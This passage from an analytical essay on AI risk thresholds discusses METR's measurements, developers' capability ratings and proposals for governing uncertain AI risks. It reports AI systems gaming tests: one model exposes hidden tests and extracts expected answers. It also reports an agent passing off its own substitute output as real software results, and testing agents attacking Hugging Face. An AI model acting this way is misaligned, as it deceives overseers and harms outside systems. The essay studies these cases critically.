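The trouble with distant forecasts extends to measurements of existing models. METR's tests are among the best known of these measurements, and the forecasters had named a METR finding as something that would change their minds. METR usually reports a model's 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person takes to do a task that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

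When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual set-up. In one case, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted the source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes put it above 270 hours, and leaving them out put it at 71 hours.

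In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person about 20 hours. It completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the four tasks are left out, it has succeeded on three of six, which puts the horizon at exactly 20 hours. METR's real suite has 228 tasks as of January, but METR (2026) counts only 31 that take a person eight hours or more, so scoring a few disputed attempts at long tasks differently can change the result a great deal.

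METR also gave confidence intervals. With cheating counted as failure, the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, which excluded both of the other estimates. That interval allows for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that METR should have counted them differently. Lewis's group had made a similar complaint about the reactor study's error bounds. With the cheating left out, the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be much use.

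METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model hadn't reached OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

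Better tests could resolve some of this dispute. If METR closed the loopholes, the model would have to do the tasks or fail. But people could still reasonably disagree about what the June results mean, and running the tasks again wouldn't settle that, because the answer depends on what they want to know. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a long piece of honest engineering should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about a model that gets round restrictions might regard the same attempts as the most alarming successes in the set.

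People also disagree about how to interpret such measurements and what consequences to expect from them. For this reason, METR (2025) and the Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research.

### What disagreement can prove

The Shuttle shows that a risk can be calculable even when people persistently disagree about it. Estimates within one agency differed by a factor of a thousand, and the engineers were roughly right. The managers, who were confident in the Shuttle's safety, were ignoring the record of other rockets. Some of the disagreement about AI may be of the same kind. The tournament's results are consistent with one group being well calibrated and the other stubborn, but they don't show which is which.

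The better argument for incalculability is that nobody has found a way to decide between the two groups' estimates. Short-run accuracy doesn't favour either group, and survival to 2100 would barely favour the lower estimate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position on extinction. In Stirling's terms, the dispute is mainly about uncertainty, since both groups had accepted the same definition of the catastrophe. It isn't strong evidence of ambiguity, although the groups' agreement about a wider set of harms over a thousand years suggests that the choice of outcome matters too.

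A capability threshold doesn't depend on the chance of extinction by 2100, and some of the things a developer might estimate are easier to check. People can keep records of the number of cyberattacks in a year, for example, just as they can for failures of pumps and pipes in a reactor. The comparison with reactors has limits, though. Jackson and colleagues observe that the nuclear method assumes engineers can largely specify in advance the ways a system might fail, which fits language models badly. The comparison is also limited because attackers look for another route when a safeguard blocks them.

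### Can a wide distribution hold the disagreement?

A defender of calculation might reply that analysts can give some weight to each view and report a distribution wide enough to include both. Murray and colleagues do this when they pool their experts' estimates into a distribution that keeps the separate peaks.

This is an improvement on a single figure, but the decision can depend on the weights, and the forecasting record doesn't show what they should be. If an analyst weights the two groups in the disagreement study equally, the pooled chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent. If she gives the sceptics 90 percent of the weight, it falls to about 2.1 percent, and at 99 percent it falls to about 0.3 percent.

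Sunstein's breakeven analysis removes the need for weights only when all the estimates fall on the same side of the breakeven point. One sceptic in the study thought these estimates did. The sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying were both over the line of being "too damn high".

A distribution also requires all the estimates to be of the same quantity. The sceptics and the concerned group were estimating the same thing, so pooling their answers at least makes sense. METR's readings of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours do not all measure the same ability. Their average, about 117 hours, would not measure how long a task the model can do honestly, or how long a task it can do by any means available. Before pooling them, someone would have to decide which of those abilities the threshold was meant to limit.

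## What happened when models came near the thresholds

From May 2025, developers repeatedly had to decide whether a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and their tests rarely settled it. Their decisions test both defences of thresholds. If thresholds are precautionary, developers should apply the safeguards when the evidence is inconclusive, even if they are expensive. If thresholds are provisional, developers should revise them because of what they have learned about the danger.

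### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, and for any model the company hadn't yet established was far enough below that level of capability. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 but said it had not determined whether the model needed them.

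Part of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The average score was 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for people with Opus 4. Anthropic put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times, although every participant made critical errors.

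Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That was reasonable with such small groups. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, and within those margins the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 times (50 percent with Opus 4 and 38 percent without it) to 6.3 times (76 percent and 12 percent). Neither extreme is likely, but the trial alone couldn't establish that the uplift was below 2.8 times.

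This verdict came closer than any other in this period to using a calculated threshold. Anthropic used a probabilistic model to make its best estimates of how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. This partly supports the charge that developers treat the danger as calculable, because 2.8 looks precise and a reader can't tell how much harm it would allow. But Anthropic didn't rely on the number when it came out in the AI model's favour.

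The uncertainty also came from the kind of tests Anthropic used. Most were "rule-out" tests, which are easy to run but, as Karnofsky had pointed out in 2024, become less useful as models improve. A developer needs "rule-in" tests to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and these are much harder to run and typically involve trials with people. A developer may therefore go months without a firm answer.

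The precaution imposed a fairly light burden. Anthropic added software that checks questions and answers for a narrow class of weapons information, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The software used moderate extra computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic started preparing before it had a model that needed the safeguards, and it doesn't report any delay to the release.

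### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI rated it "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions. It did better than OpenAI's other models on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but worse than the median expert. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. In another SecureBio task, the agent failed to run a piece of design software, wrote its own substitute, and misrepresented the output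 as the real software's. Seven outside experts thought that it could help graduate students a great deal, but that its mistakes could set a less experienced person back by months.

OpenAI applied the rating mainly because small improvements add up. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and each recent gain looked minor by itself. The Frontier Model Forum had warned of a similar problem, which it called "risk creep". The problem is worse if each gain is too small for the tests to detect, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before will never notice a change. OpenAI's reasoning avoids this mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that other developers should copy.

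In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason, in almost the same words. By February 2026 it was routinely applying the rating to its recent models. This is sensible if each model is at least as capable as the last. But it weakens one advantage of requiring proof of safety, which is that developers have a reason to run better trials. A developer that expects its next model to be more capable has little to gain from a long trial of the current one, because it will probably need the safeguards anyway.

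### A rating that could have turned on three attempts

OpenAI's ratings for cyberattacks followed a similar course. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programmers, was below the High level in cybersecurity, but it expected a model to reach that level soon. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, carry out a whole attack in a practice network, and do such things consistently. OpenAI regards high scores on all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High rating. The practice networks, for example, have no defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on every test, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that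 it was High.

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI measured consistency by giving each model 34 challenges and averaging the success rate over three runs. The rate rose from 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex to 90 percent for the new model, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI also considers other evidence, so the rating may not have depended on those three. If it did, the yes-or-no threshold would be a poor description of the danger, which hardly changed between the two models.

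The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, which performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture", which is a fair description of precautionary activation. However, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Someone who read only that would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had shown the model to be dangerous.

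The rating again imposed a fairly small burden. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and limited access to its advanced capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

### The zone of ambiguity

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published its rewritten policy and explained what had gone wrong with the old one. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would help create agreement about the danger. When a model crossed one, the company would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act.

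Anthropic found that models could clearly approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had passed it. In biology, Claude passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, or a strong one that it was high. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but it described the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

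The trial was probably the one Hong and colleagues reported in 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. About four people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with about five without it (6.6 percent). But for a single task, the researchers estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

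People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that slightly fewer participants finished with AI than without it. But only about nine finished at all, which those who are worried can argue is too few to reveal much. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without help, a trial would need more than 600 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling. Those who are worried can also argue that small gains multiply. If AI help made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, completing all five would be more than five times as likely. The completion figures count against an effect that large, but they don't rule out a doubling.

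People could disagree even about whether to express the result in absolute or relative terms. Heron's developer defined substantial uplift as a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of people who finish. By that standard the trial is reassuring, because its completion figures are hard to reconcile with a rise of even ten points. But the same figures are compatible with AI help nearly tripling the completion rate. A larger trial would narrow both ranges, but people would still have to choose which scale to use.

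Anthropic's policy required safeguards whenever the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, so the inconclusive evidence was enough to trigger them. But Anthropic said that its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company that places the burden of proof on itself can't make a rival or a government accept the same burden. Supporters of the precautionary defence rarely discuss this limit, which matters most for dangers that one company can't control alone.

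### The commitment to pause

Anthropic had described its old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time, and the new policy dropped that language.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI say the old commitment had always been conditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

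Under the February rewrite, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it was to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors had none. Anthropic had also committed to security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model's weights, which it now recommends for the whole industry instead. It dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior researcher, along with its promise to show, when a model reached that threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

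Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's if those were more effective and would cost about the same. It began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also published a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first, the zone of ambiguity, is the only one that concerns what people know about the danger. The other two were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at the higher levels that one company could hardly build alone. On the safeguards, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible".

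Competition and cost do more to explain why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause than ambiguous evidence does, although the ambiguity made political action harder to win. If a trial in January 2026 had shown beyond doubt that Claude tripled a beginner's chance of making a weapon, Anthropic would have had a better argument to take to governments. But its competitors could still have ignored that argument, and Anthropic still couldn't have built the strongest security. The inconclusive tests also mostly concerned the ASL-3 threshold, where Anthropic had already applied the safeguards. The commitment to pause mattered most at higher thresholds, where the safeguards might be too expensive. Williams and Freund also describe competition as the company's main justification for giving up the commitment.

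This counts against the claim that the policy was precautionary at every level. Anthropic accepted precautions under uncertainty when they used some computation and annoyed some customers, but it withdrew the commitment to pause, which could have made it fall behind its competitors, before that commitment would have applied. The provisional defence would justify only part of the rewrite. Anthropic had learned that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped, which is a good reason to rely on a broader assessment of risk, but not to drop the pause.

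Anthropic also argued that its old policy could give a misleading picture of the risk, because a company has an incentive not to declare a high threshold crossed if doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since it wanted to loosen the policy. But the argument is plausible, because deciding whether a threshold has been crossed takes judgement, and the people deciding know how the answer would affect their employer.

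The same argument applies to any threshold with severe consequences. Requiring proof of safety gives a developer a reason to test thoroughly, but also a reason to find the proof convincing. One solution is to let someone outside the company make the judgement. Anthropic mainly chose to make the consequences less severe, which makes an honest judgement easier but also reduces its effect.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer the honest explanation to a commitment that the company wouldn't have followed.

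They still have several objections. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which it admits a high risk but justifies a release won't provoke the same reaction. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they call "grading its own homework". They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be pressing harder for regulation. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

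The case for honesty is partly convincing, because a promise that nobody expects a company to keep offers little protection. But some people did expect Anthropic to keep its promise, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that the company gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct it. The new commitments therefore give less assurance to anyone who relied on the old one.

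### Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic finished a model that it released in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also concludes that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

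The best evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Expert graders thought the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. Each team had a biologist and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model had made up for the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. With only six teams, chance could also have affected the order.

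However, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It accepted users' assumptions too readily and sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, all five teams' plans had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

The two conclusions are consistent because Anthropic's threshold requires a model to replace a rare specialist, and a model can be dangerous without doing that. Suppose a well-funded group that already employs such a specialist has a 2 percent chance of success alone and a 6 percent chance with the model. The model has tripled the danger from that group without replacing anyone. Someone concerned about that increase could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still object to the verdict. The dispute would be about what the threshold should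 limit, so better tests wouldn't resolve it.

Anthropic acted without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. It added filters that stop Fable 5 from answering questions about advanced biological research and pass them to an older model, and it started a programme to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities. It made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. This also affected ordinary users. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions triggered the switch to the older model.

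Anthropic thought that even with these measures, a determined and highly capable government would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It described the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty.

Under the policy Anthropic rewrote in February, as Williams and Freund describe it, crossing either weapons threshold committed the company to at least its ASL-3 safeguards, which it was already using. Declaring the threshold crossed would have brought more public alarm but perhaps few new obligations. This makes it less likely that Anthropic decided against the declaration to avoid such obligations. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable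 5.

### Astra

OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra much faster. The level above High in its framework is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it could, largely unsupervised, find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

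Twenty-five days later, after more tests, the company decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model to receive the designation. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the evidence included a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks.

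By contrast, nobody had shown conclusively whether AI models gave beginners dangerous help in a biology laboratory, even more than a year after Anthropic activated ASL-3. A cybersecurity tester can give a model a copy of real software and find out the same day whether its attack works, but a biologist has to use a harmless stand-in and wait for people to do the work by hand. When developers say they "cannot rule out" a risk, their uncertainty therefore depends partly on how quickly and realistically they can test, and it can disappear when testing is easy. A separate problem is that the test on which Astra scored 100 percent can't distinguish it from a stronger model. Critical is also the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a later model that is far more dangerous would receive the same rating.

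In July, before either announcement, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so the harm came from testing rather than from a released product. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

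These precautions were more burdensome than any of the earlier ones. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. It accepted a delay while it still didn't know whether Astra was Critical, which is what a defender of precautionary thresholds would hope for. But OpenAI had also just had a serious and embarrassing accident, so we can't tell from this case whether the threshold alone would have been enough to stop the training.

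A model can do harm while its developer is still finding out what it can do. When a threshold takes effect at release, testing continues under ordinary protections, on the assumption that the tests themselves are safe. OpenAI's framework already called for safeguards during development at the Critical level, but the model later rated Critical was not among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### A threshold declared early

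In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of progress. In September, it still considered Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers. In November, according to Zinner, it declared the threshold for automated research met because it expected such a doubling, though it had not yet observed one.

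This is an unusually cautious way to apply a threshold. It also fits the argument about incentives. A comparable declaration could have obliged Anthropic to pause under the old policy, whereas this one committed the company, under the February version, to pursue the relevant goals on its own published list. A single case can't show that the lighter obligation made the declaration easier, because the models had also improved.

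## What would change if the risk were classed as ambiguous

In all these cases, a company's own staff decided what an inconclusive test meant. Calling the risk ambiguous makes a practical difference only if it leads to a different decision or gives the decision to someone else.

Ortwin Renn, who led the work behind the Council's four classes, thinks that who should decide depends on what makes the risk difficult. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, match each difficulty with a kind of discussion. If a risk is complex, experts should debate the facts until they reach the best description they can. If it is highly uncertain, stakeholders and public interest groups should then join the experts to decide how much precaution is too much or too little. That question has no scientific answer, and cost-benefit analysis is of limited value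 when the stakes are uncertain.

If a risk is ambiguous, the people it affects should take part directly in decisions about it, for example through mediation, because the dispute is about values. Klinke and Renn define ambiguity as legitimate differences in how people interpret the same observations. The three reviewers' disagreement about what one trial of Heron meant fits that definition.

### Three ways to decide about Heron

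Suppose Heron's developer has only the small, inconclusive trial and wants to know whether to release the model.

If the risk were classed as calculable, specialists would estimate how many extra attacks Heron would cause, and the developer would release it if the estimate was below a limit chosen in advance. But the specialists would disagree about how many groups would attempt an attack, and the developer couldn't apply the rule until they agreed.

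If the risk were uncertain, the specialists would meet with biosecurity officials, vaccine researchers and public interest groups. They would consider the trial, the cost of the safeguards, and whether the developer could undo a mistaken release. Under a precautionary rule, the developer would add the filters, because the trial hasn't ruled out a substantial uplift. Klinke and Renn's precautionary strategy also includes containment and emergency planning, so the group might ask for a staged release and better outbreak detection.

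If the risk were classed as ambiguous, the group would also include ordinary people who might be harmed. The group would first ask why a rise of 20 percentage points should count as "substantial", which the specialists had treated as settled. It would hear about the trial, but also about who stands to gain from Heron and who would be exposed to an attack. It would need a voting rule, and a default in case members couldn't agree. It might release Heron with the filters, give it only to vetted laboratories, or decide that a 20-point threshold was far too lenient.

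The last two approaches would probably lead to the same decision on the filters, which impose little burden. The classification matters more when the safeguard is burdensome. If the only effective precaution were to delay Heron for a year, a strict precautionary rule would require the delay, but a panel that included patients waiting for new medicines might not.

### Biological weapons in Klinke and Renn's scheme

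Critics who want the public to decide about AI get less support from Klinke and Renn than they might expect. Using figures from Greek myth, the scheme sorts risks into six classes by how likely and how large the harm is:

| Class | Likelihood | Harm | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Nuclear energy, dams | Scientific |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases, biological weapons | Scientific, with some precaution |
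| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Sudden climate shifts, some uses of genetic engineering | Precautionary |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Lasting environmental damage that people notice only after it has spread | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | High | High, but delayed | Gradual climate change, loss of species | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

Klinke and Renn put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the Cyclops class. Under their scheme, experts would therefore remain largely in charge of developers' weapons thresholds, with some precaution added because the likelihood is uncertain.

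In Klinke and Renn's scheme, public participation is the main strategy only for Cassandra and Medusa risks, and neither class fits AI well. A Medusa risk is one that frightens the public although most experts think the harm is small. In a Cassandra risk, the harm is likely and fairly well understood, but people ignore it because it comes late. Someone who thinks both the likelihood and the size of AI's dangers are poorly understood would have to choose Pythia or Pandora, for which Klinke and Renn recommend precaution and a discussion among stakeholders about how far to take it.

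Klinke and Renn's scheme has no separate class for a risk that is both uncertain and ambiguous. They write that high uncertainty encourages ambiguity, but they assign public participation to classes where the likelihood and the harm are fairly well known. The scheme's methods are probably best combined, so that experts establish what they can and other people join when the remaining dispute is about what to tolerate. Classing AI risk as ambiguous would then add public participation to precaution without replacing it.

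### What people in the field want

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit held a discussion on thresholds. It included representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to the OECD's account, some participants doubted that AI developers could copy aviation's precise limits, because AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when its industry began to discuss thresholds.

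Participants accepted that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" involves value judgements, which a "quantification bias" can hide when the answer is a probability. They wanted governments, developers, researchers, civil society and the public to keep working on the thresholds together. They also warned against groupthink, since developers' frameworks all concentrate on similar dangers. They opposed demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk because cybercrime, for example, has a long record and AI systems acting on their own do not. The account is a short summary, so it is unclear how many participants held each view or whether the companies would have accepted a limit set by someone else.

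The best evidence on what experts want is a survey from autumn 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's own network, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The questions covered how to define and justify thresholds, who should check them, and what a company should do after crossing one. The average answers on who should set them were:

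| Who should set thresholds | Average |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents therefore disliked something close to Karnofsky's recommendation to let companies write their own rules until governments are ready. They had a clear reason, because one of the statements they agreed with most (1.54) was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

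The respondents were less sure what a panel should do. They gave almost the same mild support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), on limits from other industries (0.61) and on cost-benefit analysis (0.59). The average response was exactly zero on whether a company should be strictly forbidden to release a system that exceeds a risk threshold. Respondents probably weren't sharply divided on this, because an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement would have given a standard deviation of 2, and the largest that Schuett and colleagues report for any statement is 0.97.

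Respondents from private companies were also less supportive of outside control. They gave a score of 0.5, compared with 1.33 from everyone else, to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. A panel that included both groups would bring that disagreement into its discussions.

The survey doesn't show what the public wants. Respondents valued public input (0.66) less than input from researchers (1.43) or companies (1.12), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Anyone who logged in to the OECD's website could join a separate consultation, but only 45 people did. Twelve of them stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation.

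Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. Only 116 people completed the survey, and they may have understood terms such as "capability threshold" differently. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, although some participants raised doubts about them in their comments. Critics like Howell could therefore reasonably say that the survey's questions presupposed the point in dispute.

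### A regulator or a panel

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the survey. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help choose the thresholds as well as check them, and they want refusing a release to be a real option. They don't count industry initiatives as independent if the leading developers provide nearly all of the funding. One of their examples is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which crossed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks in March 2025. Google published the result and sped up its work on safeguards, but Google alone had decided where to set the level and how to respond.

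Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, whose makers can't be the only judges of their own products. This is a good argument for independence but a weaker one for deliberation. Drug regulators mostly employ specialists who decide under powers granted by law, and they don't put each new drug to a vote of patients and manufacturers. A society could copy that model for AI without a panel of affected people if its legislators were willing to tell the regulator how much risk to allow.

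### Writing the disaster first and pricing it afterwards

A panel would also need to know what it was deliberating about, and a procedure that Carpenter and his co-authors borrow from terrorism insurance could help. The US Treasury has asked insurers to imagine an attack of a kind that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The scenario specifies the street corner and the wind direction, and insurers estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for workers.

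Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this routinely for AI. A public or private agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate community of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They also update their estimates for disasters that have happened. The agency adds up the estimates, publishes the story with the new total, and writes another story.

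The total is a sum of frequencies multiplied by losses. If underwriters think an imagined disaster would occur once in 200 years and cost 40 billion dollars, it adds an expected 200 million dollars a year. The gain from the procedure depends on how likely an ordinary analyst was to think of the disaster anyway. If $\pi$ is that probability, $\lambda$ the yearly frequency and $\xi$ the average loss, the ordinary analyst's estimate is wrong on average by

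$$(\pi - 1)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If the chance of having thought of it is 30 percent, this comes to −$140 million a year, so the ordinary analyst underestimates the risk by $140 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the story writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A writer's job is to make a catastrophe vivid, and a vivid story could frighten a regulator into banning something harmless. Underwriters who didn't help write the story are freer to call it extremely unlikely. The stories could be useful even if nobody trusted the prices, because a detailed sequence of events shows where someone could interrupt it. In a fictional chemical attack on the New York subway, for instance, the authorities might watch laboratories for missing supplies or warn passengers.

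However, the terrorism precedent supports only half of this. The Treasury mainly asked insurers to estimate their losses from a bomb, which they can work out from their policies and a map, not the probability of the bomb. Estimating the frequency of an AI catastrophe is harder, and the Atlanta exercise gives no evidence that underwriters can do it.

Detail can also mislead underwriters. An attack on a particular city in a particular month is much less likely than the same kind of attack anywhere at any time, but people often find the detailed version easier to believe. If there are 50 equally likely cities and 12 equally likely months, the general event is 600 times as likely as the one in the story. The price therefore depends heavily on how wide a class of events each underwriter thinks the story represents.

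Carpenter and colleagues admit that estimates of a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be checked against reality. When they add errors to their mathematical model, they assume that the errors average out to zero, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. This assumption is generous, because if every underwriter overestimates or underestimates AI disasters by a factor of three, a hundred more stories won't reveal the error. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that an analyst who has imagined many disasters may become overconfident about the ones she hasn't. Their calculation of how long the exercise should continue depends on the value of the next disaster, which nobody has imagined yet.

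The procedure is a reasonable response to ignorance, and unlike Howell's proposal it doesn't require an insurer to pay for the catastrophe. But even if underwriters agreed on how often a scenario would occur and how much it would cost in dollars, citizens could still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

### An argument where a number is missing

A developer can sometimes use a safety case to justify a decision with a structured argument instead of a probability, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument. Regulators already require safety cases for some aviation systems, medical devices and defence software. In the survey, experts mostly agreed (0.97) that a company should prepare one when a model exceeds a capability threshold. OpenAI's plans from November 2026 also include safety cases.

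Suppose Heron's developer wants to train a successor by having it practise hacking on simulated networks. To calculate the risk, the developer's staff would need the probability that the model tries to break out and the probability that it succeeds. They have no good estimate of either. In a safety case, they could claim instead that the model can't damage outside systems during training. They might support this by showing that the training machines have no connection to the internet, that staff inspect every file before it leaves the building, and that a team of hackers spent a month trying to get out and failed.

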